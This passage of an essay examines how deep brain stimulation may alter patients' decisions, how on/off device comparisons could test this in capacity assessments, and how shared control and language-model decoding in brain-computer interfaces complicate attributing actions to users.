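They also do not show that the current acted alone. Between the operation and the new behaviour, the disease advanced, doctors changed the drugs, and patients regained abilities or peace of mind that they had lacked for years. The operation itself may also matter. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae* cites a study in which patients scored higher for anger in the months after surgery, and higher still if the surgeon had made more passes with the electrode. Their scores did not change when the stimulator was off, which suggests that tissue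 damage was the cause. The manic man and the two hypomanic patients provide better evidence that the current was responsible, since their moods changed when clinicians altered the settings.

### A threshold for deciding

Stimulation may also affect choices in a way that neither patients nor their families would easily notice. Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. Someone watching a cloud of moving dots, for example, has to say whether it is drifting left or right. Each moment provides a little noisy evidence, which she adds to a running total, x. In a short interval dt, the total changes by

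$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

The drift rate v is the average strength of the evidence for the correct answer, s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random fluctuation. She answers as soon as the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. The distance between them, a, is the boundary separation, and a larger value means that she demands more evidence before committing herself. If she starts halfway between the boundaries, her chance of error and her mean decision time are

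$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{2s^2}\right)$$

Her measured reaction time is somewhat longer, because it includes seeing the dots and pressing the button. With the noise set to 1, the formulas give these results, with time in arbitrary units:

| Choice | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
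| Easy, cautious | 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Easy, hasty | 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Hard, same threshold | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Hard, raised threshold | 0.5 | 4 | 12% | 3.05 |

Halving the boundary separation on an easy choice more than doubles the errors and cuts the decision time by about 70%. On a hard choice, where the evidence is half as strong, a person must double the separation and take four times as long to keep her errors at 12%. If she leaves the separation unchanged, she makes as many errors as someone with half the separation makes on the easy choice.

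The subthalamic nucleus seems to help people raise the decision threshold. According to Frank and colleagues' theory, the frontal cortex excites the nucleus when options conflict, and the nucleus then briefly holds back every response, leaving time for more evidence to arrive. Stimulation weakens the cortex's influence on the nucleus, so the pause may be too short or not happen at all.

A patient affected in this way would have little to notice. She would look at the same evidence as before and choose the side it favoured, but she would stop looking sooner, which could feel to her like having made up her mind. This is an inference from the model, but it fits Glannon's (2014) general point in *Philosophical reflections on therapeutic brain stimulation* that these devices work outside awareness. Glannon does not think that this in itself deprives patients of control, since healthy people are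 also unaware of most of the brain processes behind their actions.

### Testing the threshold in patients

In *Hold your horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) asked Parkinson's patients and healthy people to choose between options that had previously led to rewards with different probabilities. The hardest choices were between two options that had both led to rewards often. Healthy people slowed down on these choices, and so did patients who had no implant or whose implant was off. Patients with stimulation on sped up, whether or not they had taken their medication.

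Cavanagh and colleagues (2011) used the same task and also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A slow rhythm called theta normally grows stronger over the middle of the frontal cortex when options conflict, and the increase usually goes with a higher threshold. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) recount in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* that stimulation reversed this increase. The finding supports the idea that stimulation disturbs communication between the cortex and the nucleus, rather than simply speeding up patients' hand movements.

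Other groups have found similar effects with different tasks. In *Subthalamic nucleus stimulation impairs emotional conflict adaptation in Parkinson's disease*, 11 patients named the emotion on a face while ignoring a word printed over it. They slowed down when the word didn't match the face, but only with stimulation off. Herz, Frank and colleagues review three studies of a task in which the position of a signal can lead people to press the wrong button. If stimulation removes a brake, it should cause extra errors mainly among the fastest responses. Two of the studies found this, and the third found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

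Stimulation may lead to hasty choices even without conflict. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, gave 12 patients an easy version of the moving-dots task and told them before each trial to be either fast or accurate. When told to be fast, the patients took 671 milliseconds to respond with stimulation off and 485 with it on, and their error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.9%. When told to be accurate, they made about 4% errors with stimulation on or off. In the fitted model, a lower decision threshold accounted for the change under time pressure. The evidence is weaker for the increase in errors than for the increase in speed, because healthy volunteers with no implant also had different error rates in their two sessions (6.7% and 4.3%), and the analysis did not show that the patients' difference was reliably larger.

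Leimbach and colleagues tested whether stimulation affects decisions made without conflict, time pressure or reward. Thirteen patients watched a cartoon mouse repeatedly face left or right and predicted which way it would run. It faced the correct way 70% of the time, and patients could watch for as long as they liked. Stimulation did not change their speed, their accuracy or how quickly their decision threshold fell as they waited. With so few patients, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that stimulation does not make people hasty in every kind of decision.

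Patients without stimulation are also slower, shakier and less comfortable, which complicates comparisons between whole sessions with the device on and off. Herz, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, avoided this problem with a closed-loop device that switched on whenever the beta rhythm in the nucleus rose above the patient's median level. Because the rhythm fluctuates, the current came at different moments in different trials, so they could compare trials within one session. Seven patients completed the experiment. Without stimulation, they took about 677 milliseconds longer when only 8% of the dots moved together than when 50% did.

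Stimulation reduced this slowing only if it arrived between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In trials with current in that window, the threshold did not rise as it usually does on hard choices. To check that the beta rhythm itself was not responsible, the researchers went back to the session without stimulation, marked the moments when the device would have switched on, and found nothing unusual in those trials. Overall, stimulation reduced the slowing by only about 7% and did not change accuracy.

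The narrow window seriously complicates attributing a particular choice. The device was in use throughout the session, but it affected a given decision only if current flowed during a particular tenth of a second. An investigator would need a record of when the current flowed and would have to match it to when the patient began to deliberate. The relevant moment may also vary. Herz, Frank and colleagues describe a later experiment in which short bursts affected decision time only if they came around the onset of the dots, and affected hand speed if they came several hundred milliseconds later. The two effects were unrelated across patients, so faster movement alone does not explain the hasty decisions.

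Not all the evidence points to the threshold alone. London, Pourfar and Mogilner (2019), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses*, tested eight patients using sounds and found the loss of accuracy that a lower threshold predicts, but only on left-sided trials. In *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, small currents in the nucleus changed several components of the model. The model is also a simplification. *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics* points out that the standard version keeps the threshold constant during a decision, although in many situations it would make sense to require less evidence as time passes.

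A simpler possibility is that stimulation weakens an automatic tendency to hold still. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* reports that 19 patients reacted faster under stimulation but also responded more often when they should have done nothing. Both changes were associated with the extent to which the current reached fibres connecting the nucleus to cortical areas involved in preparing movement. The benefit and the side effect may therefore share a pathway, in which case more precise targeting could not fully separate them.

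Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so researchers can count a hasty choice as an error, but many real choices have no correct answer. On some trials in *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go*, patients were free to respond or refrain, and they chose to respond more often when stimulated. No observer could call any one of those choices a mistake, and the stimulation's influence can be seen only by comparing many trials.

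### Haste and recklessness

Up to about a quarter of Parkinson's patients on medication develop impulse control disorders, such as pathological gambling and compulsive shopping. These disorders mostly improve after subthalamic surgery, even though a patient who stops deliberating early might seem likely to gamble or overspend. Some patients, however, develop them for the first time after surgery.

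Herz and colleagues' 2024 review attributes the improvement to reduced medication. Dopamine treatment can make patients more sensitive to possible gains and less sensitive to costs, and successful surgery lets doctors lower the dose. Stimulation shortens deliberation, but in most studies it does not change how patients weigh a small reward now against a larger one later. Patients who decide quickly may even fall back on habit, which in Parkinson's disease tends to mean caution about risk. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites a 12-month comparison of patients with and without implants that is consistent with this explanation. In that study, lower medication largely explained an early fall in impulsive behaviour after surgery.

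A failure to raise the threshold therefore explains the more dramatic cases poorly. The manic man's debts and grandiosity involved much more than haste, and Mr. B.'s electrodes were not in the subthalamic nucleus. Current reaching circuits for emotion or reward is a more likely cause in both cases.

Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can also restrain action. According to *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, one second of high-frequency stimulation on the right side made participants more averse to risk when they decided whether to bet. In *20 Hz beta stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus improves response inhibition*, Kricheldorff, Sauer and Witt (2025) report a double-blind test of 17 patients. At 20 pulses a second, far below the usual treatment rate, the patients became better at holding back a response.

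## Comparing a person's choices with the device on and off

Mr. B. went back to his old favourites only when his stimulators ran down or switched off by accident. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes that clinicians compare a patient's choices with the device on and off deliberately. When a patient with a brain stimulator has to choose a medical treatment, clinicians would ask for her decision once with the current on and once with it off.

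### Asking twice

A device can affect such a decision in two ways. It has a *threshold effect* if it changes whether the patient is competent to decide, and a *supra-threshold effect* if she is competent with the device on or off but chooses differently.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a patient has the legal capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her decision. If she cannot do any one of these, she lacks capacity only if the reason is an impairment of her mind or brain. Capacity concerns one decision at a time, so a patient might be able to agree to a blood test but not to choose between two operations.

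Meier and D'Sa illustrate the threshold effect with a fictional patient, Margaret, who is 52 and has drug-resistant epilepsy. Stimulation works well for her, but when it is off, she has seizures that make it hard to retain and weigh information, so her clinicians should check that the device is running before asking her to make a complicated decision. The manic man in Leentjens's report was competent only with his device off, so neither state is a safe default. Meier and D'Sa therefore recommend that clinicians switch the device to its other state at least once whenever a patient seems to lack capacity. The Act requires all practicable steps to help people decide for themselves, and Meier and D'Sa would try the switch even if it had only a slim chance of working.

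Ruth, also fictional, has Parkinson's disease and has just learned she has bowel cancer. Her surgeons offer two operations. The simpler one would create a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which would make her life more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. The harder one is an attempt to remove the cancer. Ruth's stimulator helps her move but lowers her mood. With it on, she understands both options but finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable and doubts she could bear the recovery. With it off, she is still competent, her mood is better, and she feels more confident about the harder operation.

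Stimulation can also change how real patients weigh risks, but the direction can differ between patients. In *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, patients bet less often on average under stimulation, but those whose active contacts lay lower in the nucleus tended to bet more. Other choices may not depend on the device. Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, found no effect on choices between sooner and later rewards in 40 patients.

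Clinicians have to wait between the two consultations for the effects of the current to fade or build up, and fading can take up to a few hours. If the patient gives the same answer both times, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. A competent patient may refuse the procedure and still choose her treatment, and clinicians must not treat an implant as evidence that someone lacks capacity.

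### Which answer to follow

Meier and D'Sa offer five ways to proceed if the answers differ. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that her stimulator is normally on and that she would choose the harder operation with it off.

| Strategy | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she made in her usual device state | Stoma | Her usual state may change after the operation |
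| Follow her latest choice | Removal of the cancer | She may have spent very little time in the state in which she made it |
| Follow her earliest choice | Stoma | She had the least time and information when she made it |
| Confront her with the reasons she gave in the other state | Unknown | If she still gives different answers, there is no neutral state from which to judge them |
| Redesign the treatment options until she makes the same choice in both states | Unknown | Medicine may not allow it, or it may leave her with too little choice |

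Choosing by date is arbitrary in Ruth's case. If she had happened to attend the first consultation with her device off, her earliest and latest choices would have been reversed. Following the earliest would also require a change in the law, which lets a competent patient revise her decision. The argument for following the choice she makes in her usual state is better, because she will probably live with the result in that state and is more likely to keep accepting it. But if her doctors later had to reduce the stimulation, she might regret having left the cancer in place.

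Confrontation takes the most work. A clinician asks Ruth for her decision and her reasons, and writes the reasons down word for word. After the waiting period, the clinician asks for both again with the device in its other state, and only then shows her what she said before and asks whether she wants to reconsider. Because Ruth has judged her earlier answer in only one state, a fair comparison would require the clinician to switch the device back and let her respond to the second set of reasons too. Meier and D'Sa expect this strategy to give the most detailed picture but to take too much of clinicians' time.

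Ruth may also be unable to tell which of her reasons come from the current. Meier and D'Sa note that patients tend to fit its effects into a coherent story about why they decided as they did. A clinician could check each set of reasons against Ruth's life story, but few clinicians know a patient well enough to notice subtle changes. A relative might, but involving one would require Ruth's consent and could add another influence on her decision.

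Redesigning the options avoids having to choose between the two answers. For example, Ruth might accept the harder operation whether the device was on or off if the hospital promised more help during her recovery. But a hospital could also force agreement by withdrawing options until only one was left.

### What remains when the current stops

The comparison works only if switching the device off removes its influence. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mosley, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient whose mania continued after stimulation stopped. The patient, a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease, received electrodes in both subthalamic nuclei. His long-standing depression and anxiety lifted as soon as stimulation began, and he and his wife strongly resisted further adjustments, fearing that his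 depression would return. Nine months after the operation, clinicians activated an additional contact on the right side to treat his remaining symptoms.

A week after he left hospital, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back to have the device adjusted. Police then stopped him for dangerous driving, and a psychiatric assessment found him severely manic. He believed his clinicians were conspiring with senior police officers to ruin his reputation, and he threatened to kill his wife. When clinicians turned the device off, his movement symptoms returned at once, but the mania and delusions continued. He spent six weeks in a psychiatric ward, where he was treated with lithium and an antipsychotic drug. At his and his family's request, his clinicians then gradually restored the earlier settings. His good mood came back without the mania,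 but he never accepted that he had been mentally ill or that the stimulation had contributed.

The timing suggests that the change in stimulation set off his mania, which began soon afterward. The mania also did not return under the old settings, although the lithium may have helped. Yet an on/off comparison during those six weeks would have found him manic in both states, which might have seemed to rule out the device as the cause. Mosley and colleagues knew of no earlier report like theirs, so such cases may be rare, but this one shows that a symptom can outlast the stimulation that set it off.

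Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, separates two meanings of "reversible". An effect may be reversible because it is temporary, like a cold, or in the stronger sense that someone can control when it stops. The supervisor's mania was temporary, but nobody could end it by turning off the stimulator. On/off comparisons need effects that are reversible in the stronger sense. Pugh argues that many effects of stimulation are reversible in this stronger sense, at least in the short term, but accepts that others are not. For example, some patients with movement disorders have kept the benefits of years of stimulation after the current stopped.

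Benefits can persist in psychiatric patients too. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* (Maatoug, Valero-Cabré and colleagues, 2020) describes a man who had been severely ill for nearly a decade. His score on the severity scale used for Mr. B. fell from 22 to 3 within three months of starting stimulation. At a routine check three months later, his psychiatrist found that the battery was flat, and nobody could establish how long it had been flat. With the patient's agreement, the doctors did not replace it. After another year he still had no complaints, and his score was 7.

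Maatoug and colleagues consider a placebo effect, a lasting effect of brief stimulation, tissue changes from the surgery, spontaneous recovery, and some combination of stimulation, medication and expectation. Expectation alone does not easily explain why he stayed well for a year after learning that the device was off. But it could distort a comparison like Ruth's. Maatoug and colleagues cite a review of 126 Parkinson's patients which estimated that placebo effects made up 39% of the improvement under stimulation. If Ruth believes that the device makes her gloomy, she may feel braver just because she saw someone switch it off. Not telling her whether it is on would help, but she could probably tell from her stiffness or tremor.

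### Off is a state of its own

Switching the device off does not return a patient to her condition before surgery. The electrodes have scarred some tissue, the disease has advanced, and doctors have usually reduced her medication. In *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) found that experiments with the device on and off give more mixed results on impulsivity than the fall in impulse control disorders after surgery would suggest. Comparing choices with the device on and off keeps the reduced medication from distorting the result, but it cannot show what Ruth would have chosen if she had never had the implant.

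After years of stimulation, the brain may also have come to depend on it. In *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 patients, including 28 whose stimulator battery had shut down. For most of the 28, movement symptoms worsened only temporarily or not at all, but three became so rigid and unwell that they needed intensive care. Because the study excluded deliberate switch-offs, it does not show how risky a few supervised hours without stimulation would be.

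Switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric illness may bring the illness back. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* reports that when the battery ran out in a patient who had responded well to stimulation for depression, the patient abruptly became suicidal and needed hospital care. The patient received a new battery a few weeks later but took several months to regain the full benefit. Patients in the same study had recovered quickly after planned switch-offs, so the length of the interruption may matter. Meier and D'Sa accept that their method suits psychiatric patients less well, because the distress and danger may outweigh what the comparison could reveal. If a patient was suicidal with the device off and refused cancer surgery, her answer would be a poor check on the one she gave while well.

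### What a discrepancy proves

Even if the device could be switched off safely and completely, different answers with it on and off would not prove that it affected the choice, because people facing hard choices change their minds anyway. Suppose Ruth is torn and would choose the stoma 70% of the time, whether her device is on or off. If her two answers were independent, they would differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the device did matter, and she would choose the stoma 70% of the time with it on and 40% with it off, her answers would differ 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. A single comparison could barely distinguish the two cases, and in the second case her answers would match 46% of the time despite the device's effect.

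Clinicians could ask her several times in each state to find out how much her answers vary. But she would remember her earlier answers, and might repeat them to seem consistent or change them because she had thought of an objection. Even after a single switch she remembers the other state, so the device setting is never the only thing that has changed when she gives her second answer.

Suppose, though, that repeated testing shows that Ruth reliably chooses the stoma with the device on and the harder operation with it off. Her choice depends on the device, but the comparison doesn't establish which choice is her own. That requires a separate view about which mood distorts judgment. Because the device lowers Ruth's mood, people might think the choice she makes with it off is her own. Another patient's stimulator might relieve a depression, so that she wants the harder operation with it on and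 thinks nothing is worth the trouble with it off. Most people would probably trust the choice she makes with the device on.

This problem is smaller for threshold effects, because the legal test sets a standard independent of the device. An assessor can check whether Margaret retains and weighs information without deciding which state is really her. No such standard exists for choosing between two competent answers. Meier and D'Sa present their method as a way to get more authentic preferences, but they take no position on what authenticity is, and they allow that a patient's authentic preference may be the one she expresses under stimulation.

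Matching answers can also mislead. Ruth might choose the stoma with the device on because she is gloomy, and with it off because she is stiff and exhausted. The device would then have influenced her choice in both states, even though the choice was the same. This is the problem of two sufficient causes, which also defeats the simple counterfactual test. If clinicians asked for her reasons both times, as the confrontation strategy requires, they might notice that the reasons differed.

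A patient can still learn something from experiencing both states. Pugh points out that some treatments change people so deeply that they cannot know beforehand what the change will be like. The man in Leentjens's report had to choose between mania and immobility while in one of those states, but he had already experienced both.

### Adaptive stimulators and AI assistants

A closed-loop stimulator's output changes with the patient's brain activity, so it has no single "on" state to compare with "off". Clinicians could switch it off to test whether stimulation matters at all, hold its output constant to test whether the adjustments matter, or change the thresholds at which it responds. But a test in a quiet consulting room could miss the most important effects. The imagined woman whose device suppressed her grief might give the same answers there with it on or off, and the difference might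 appear only in a situation such as a funeral.

Similarly, the doctor with the AI software could judge the case again without it. But removing the software removes information as well as influence. If its draft mentions a fracture she had missed, she *should* change her mind. So if her two judgments differ, she could have learned something from the software or simply deferred to it. Comparing her judgments under different versions of the software would distinguish these possibilities better than switching it off. An investigator could reverse only the recommended treatment, as in the experiment that separates copying from independent agreement, or restore only the missing scan to test whether the filter changed her decision.

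Some of these comparisons are easier with software than with electrodes. Engineers can copy a program, change one component and run it on the same case, without surgery or a waiting period. Logs can record what the doctor saw, in what order, and what she edited. The doctor can also read her own unaided reasoning and the program's draft side by side, while Ruth's device can never be on and off at once. But a program may give different answers to the same question, and its maker may replace it, so an investigator needs the saved version and its original output. Long conversations are harder to rerun, because if the assistant replies differently, the person may ask a different next question.

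Nobody can copy the doctor, though, and she cannot choose to forget a draft she has read. She could record her own judgment before opening the draft, so that the draft doesn't influence it, but the comparison works only in that order. A break like the four weeks in the Singapore study weakens the memory of particular films, but it would not undo habits formed over years of use.

Those habits can bias the comparison in either direction. If the doctor has learned from the software to spot signs she used to miss, she will do well without it, and the comparison will understate its influence on her. If she has lost practice, she will do worse without it than she did before she first used it, and the comparison will make the software look more helpful than it has been. To correct this, an investigator would need records of her work from before she used the software, or records from similar doctors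 who have never used it.

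## Control when AI completes a brain-computer interface user's action

A paralysed person who switches off a brain–computer interface (BCI) may be unable to act at all. An investigator may therefore have no unaided action to compare with the system's output, as there would be with a doctor who can still judge a case without her software. To find out who controlled the result, the investigator has to follow the user's signal through the system and look for what the machine added.

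### From brain signal to action

Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018, *Brain–Computer Interfaces*) divide a brain-computer interface into four elements. The user produces brain activity, for example by imagining that she moves her right hand. Sensors measure the activity. A decoder finds the relevant part of the recording and classifies it, and the classification becomes a command to a device such as a wheelchair.

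The machine already contributes to the action at the decoding stage, because it has to infer the user's command from her brain activity. It infers "turn right" when the most likely match for that activity is what the system recorded in training as she imagined moving her right hand. Wolkenstein and colleagues call such evidence inconclusive, because the algorithm detects correlations and some uncertainty always remains. A wrong match can send the wheelchair left even though the user did everything correctly.

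Many systems also infer the user's goal. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) describes a robotic arm that a participant used to pick up and drink from a bottle of coffee. The decoder recognised a single grasp signal, which the system turned into one of four hand actions depending on where the hand was and how far the task had progressed.

Other systems correct the path. The user of one brain-controlled wheelchair can give four commands (forward, stop, left and right), and the chair follows walls and steers around obstacles by itself. In Card and colleagues' home speech system, the eye-tracking menu makes a small correction by pulling the gaze cursor towards the centre of nearby buttons. Speech systems also predict words.

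Engineers call it shared control when the executed command combines the user's decoded command with one the machine computes, but they do not always use the label. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found explicit discussion of shared control in only 18 papers, 27% of those it covered, although exoskeletons and robotic arms commonly received a general command from the user and determined the details using their own sensors.

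### Blending two commands

The basic rule for shared control is a weighted average:

$$u_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

Each command u is a vector with a direction and a speed, and α is the weight given to the machine's command, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user's command points east, the machine's points north, both have speed 1, and α is 0.7. The executed command is then 0.3 east and 0.7 north, which points about 67° from east towards north. Its speed is only 0.76, because averaging commands that point in different directions gives a slower one. If the two commands pointed in opposite directions and α were 0.5, the arm would not move.

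It is tempting to conclude that the machine was 70% of the author of this movement. Other cases show why α cannot mean that.

| User's command | Machine's command | α | Executed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, speed 1 | North, speed 1 | 0.7 | 67° towards north, speed 0.76 |
| East, speed 1 | East, speed 1 | 0.7 | East, speed 1 |
| East, speed 1 | East, speed 1 | 0 | East, speed 1 |
| East, speed 0.2 | North, speed 1 | 0.3 | 65° towards north, speed 0.33 |

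When the two commands are identical, their weighted average is the same whatever the value of α, so the user would have produced the same movement without help. In the last row, the machine has less than a third of the weight but largely determines the direction, because the user's decoded signal is weak.

The formula also treats the two commands as independent, and they seldom are. If the machine pushes the arm north because the user has been steering towards a cup there, its command carries out her goal. She also watches the arm and adjusts her own command to what it does. A better test of her control is whether the arm would have acted differently if she had had a different goal, such as going to a plate if she had wanted that instead of the cup. A system with an α of 0.9 could pass this test if it inferred goals well, and one with an α of 0.3 could fail it if her signal was weak and the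 system kept steering the arm towards the cup.

### An AI copilot

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this kind of help in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. Three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down wore caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). They had to move a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and use a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

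EEG signals are noisy. According to the team's dataset record, *Data* (2025), the decoder combined a neural network with a Kalman filter, which estimates steady movement from unreliable measurements. A second AI system, the copilot, monitored the decoded movements through a camera and inferred what the user was trying to do, without tracking the user's eyes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández explains that this can work because the hard part is finding out the person's goal. Once it is known, the movements that follow are often stereotyped and easy to assist.

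All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. It made the paralysed man almost four times better at the cursor task (4.3 times in the dataset record, which describes an earlier version of the paper). He moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. The reported results make that plausible but do not establish it, because they measure how well people reached assigned goals. A person can reach an assigned target faster while losing the ability to change her mind on the way. Asking participants to switch targets halfway would test more directly whether they keep control. Feeding the copilot random brain signals would show how much it can do without the user's guidance. Fernández also points out that the study included only one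 patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life, where people choose among more than four objects and have no preset list of goals.

Some systems go further: the user's brain signal only starts a programmed action and the machine completes it, so α in effect jumps from 0 to 1. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that such systems can outperform direct control, but cites evidence that users prefer more control, which is a reason not to judge a copilot by speed alone. Attribution will become harder if several people share several robots, as *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* proposed for everyday activities in January 2026. A blending rule would then need a weight for every person and every robot.

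### Words the user did not choose

A wheelchair user may not care which route the chair takes across a room. Maslen and Rainey argue that speech is different, because how people say something is often part of what they want to express. Someone who speaks through a machine therefore needs control over the process as well as the goal.

Speech decoders nevertheless depend on language models, because they can rarely identify every sound from brain recordings alone. Card and colleagues' system for the man with ALS searches for likely sequences of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. When he finishes a sentence, it decodes the whole recording again, and a large language model rescores the candidate sentences. With the newer decoder, this final step took a median of 1.8 seconds. The finished sentence can therefore differ from the words he saw while speaking.

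A language model can override the brain signal. Suppose a woman tries to say "the news is grave". The recording fits "grave" three times better than "great", a word that differs by one sound. But the language model, without using the recording, rates "the news is great" as 50 times more likely. Combining these gives odds of 50 to 3 in favour of "great", a probability of about 94%. The same rule would correct many real decoding errors, but it is least reliable when someone wants to say something unusual.

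In the home study, the man changed about one word in eight in the sentences he corrected. He left about a quarter of all sentences "mostly correct", although he could make corrections during most of the study. One sentence he rated this way was "very decision because you will see so many jokes". So an uncorrected sentence is weak evidence that the user meant every word of it.

It can also be hard to say what the correct sentence would have been. Maslen and Rainey distinguish technical accuracy, which requires each processing step to represent the previous one faithfully, from semantic accuracy, which requires the output to match what the user wanted to say. Researchers know the correct sentence when they ask someone to repeat one from a screen. Card and colleagues' system got more than 99% of words right in such tests, but was less consistent in free conversation. In conversation, only the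 user can judge whether the output is right, and people often begin to speak with what Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention. For example, they may know that they want to disagree but not have chosen the words. If the device supplies suitable words, they may not be able to tell whether they would have chosen the same ones.

Newer systems make this problem more pressing because they let people speak more freely. The implant maker Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had moved from repeating researchers' sentences to choosing her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. Choosing her own words is far more useful to her, but it means outsiders have no script to check the output against.

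The time a user has to catch mistakes also matters. Maslen and Rainey compare speech BCIs with predictive text on a phone, where the writer sees a draft and must still press "send". The home system also shows words on a screen, and the synthetic voice, if he uses it, comes at the end of the sentence. A continuous voice gives the user less chance to review the words before they are spoken. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes implants that turned one patient's brain signals directly into intelligible speech and let another, a trained singer, sing a scale. Such systems restore the immediacy of ordinary speech, but the listener may hear an error as soon as the speaker does.

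Some users also let a chatbot write for them. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and he uses it to move a computer cursor. One of his replies on X described him as "typing this straight from my brain". Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith confirmed to *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked Grok, a chatbot made by another of Musk's companies, to turn text he supplied into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

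The reports are accurate, but the implant did not compose the replies. It gave Smith a cursor, which he used to work with a chatbot, as anyone with a mouse could. He also chose among suggested answers. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked a suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which he called creative and funny. He decided whether to send the suggestion, although the idea was not his. Tangermann suggests that Musk, who controls Neuralink, Grok and X, could influence what Smith says, but offers no evidence that he has.

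A language model connected more closely to the brain could have to infer much more of what the user means. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes a hypothetical decoder that detects only frustration. The language model must infer from context whether the user wants help, wants to change tasks or is in physical discomfort. The decoder has reduced a complicated state to a simple signal, and the model expands it into a fluent sentence that may not be what the person meant. This risk grows with the share of the message that the model supplies. The argument is conceptual, and it applies less to Card and colleagues' system, in which the user's attempted speech sounds constrain every word.

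### Is an output that the user failed to stop her action?

Suppose the woman who tried to say "the news is grave" was telling her sister about their father's test results. Her screen shows "the news is great." She has two seconds to cancel the sentence before the synthetic voice reads it aloud, but she doesn't cancel it, and her sister postpones a visit.

Whether this was the woman's action depends partly on what kind of control she had. Maslen and Rainey use Steinert and colleagues' distinction between *executory control* (the ability to start an action), *guidance control* (the ability to steer it once it is under way), and *veto control* (the ability to stop it). On Steinert and colleagues' account, a BCI event can be an action even if the body does not move, provided that the person's intention causes it in the right way and the person has executory or guidance control; veto control alone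 is not enough. By this standard, speaking to her sister was the woman's action, since she started it and shaped most of the words, but she did not intentionally say that the news was great.

The answer changes if she was only rehearsing the conversation in her head and the device spoke it aloud. She would then have neither started nor steered the output, and could only have stopped it. On this account the output would not be her action, although her failure to stop it might be an omission.

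This seems right for an occasional misfire, but less so for a device that routinely predicts what its user wants and acts unless she stops it. If she were happy with everything the device did all day, she would hardly have acted at all. A defender could reply that she acted when she started the device, just as someone who drives across a country acts even though they change gear without thinking. That reply works only if she knew roughly what the device would do.

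Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu's *When Thinking is Doing* focuses more on the law, which commonly defines an act as a willed movement of the body. In their example, Bob controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining its movements. During an argument the arm punches a man, and Bob says he did not intend it. Taken literally, the definition means Bob would not have acted even if he had meant to throw the punch, because his body never moved. Rainey and colleagues find this absurd and would broaden the definition so that the law treats BCI-mediated actions largely like any others.

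They still think that Bob's excuse deserves more attention than it would if he had used his own fist. A person can imagine throwing a punch without deciding to throw one, and nobody knows exactly what distinguishes the two in the brain. A device may therefore act on a plan that its user has not decided to carry out. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this limits how much control any such device can give even a skilled user. The problem is probably smaller for devices that respond to attempted rather than imagined movement. The man in the home study moves his facial muscles without making a sound, which is further from private thought than silent rehearsal is.

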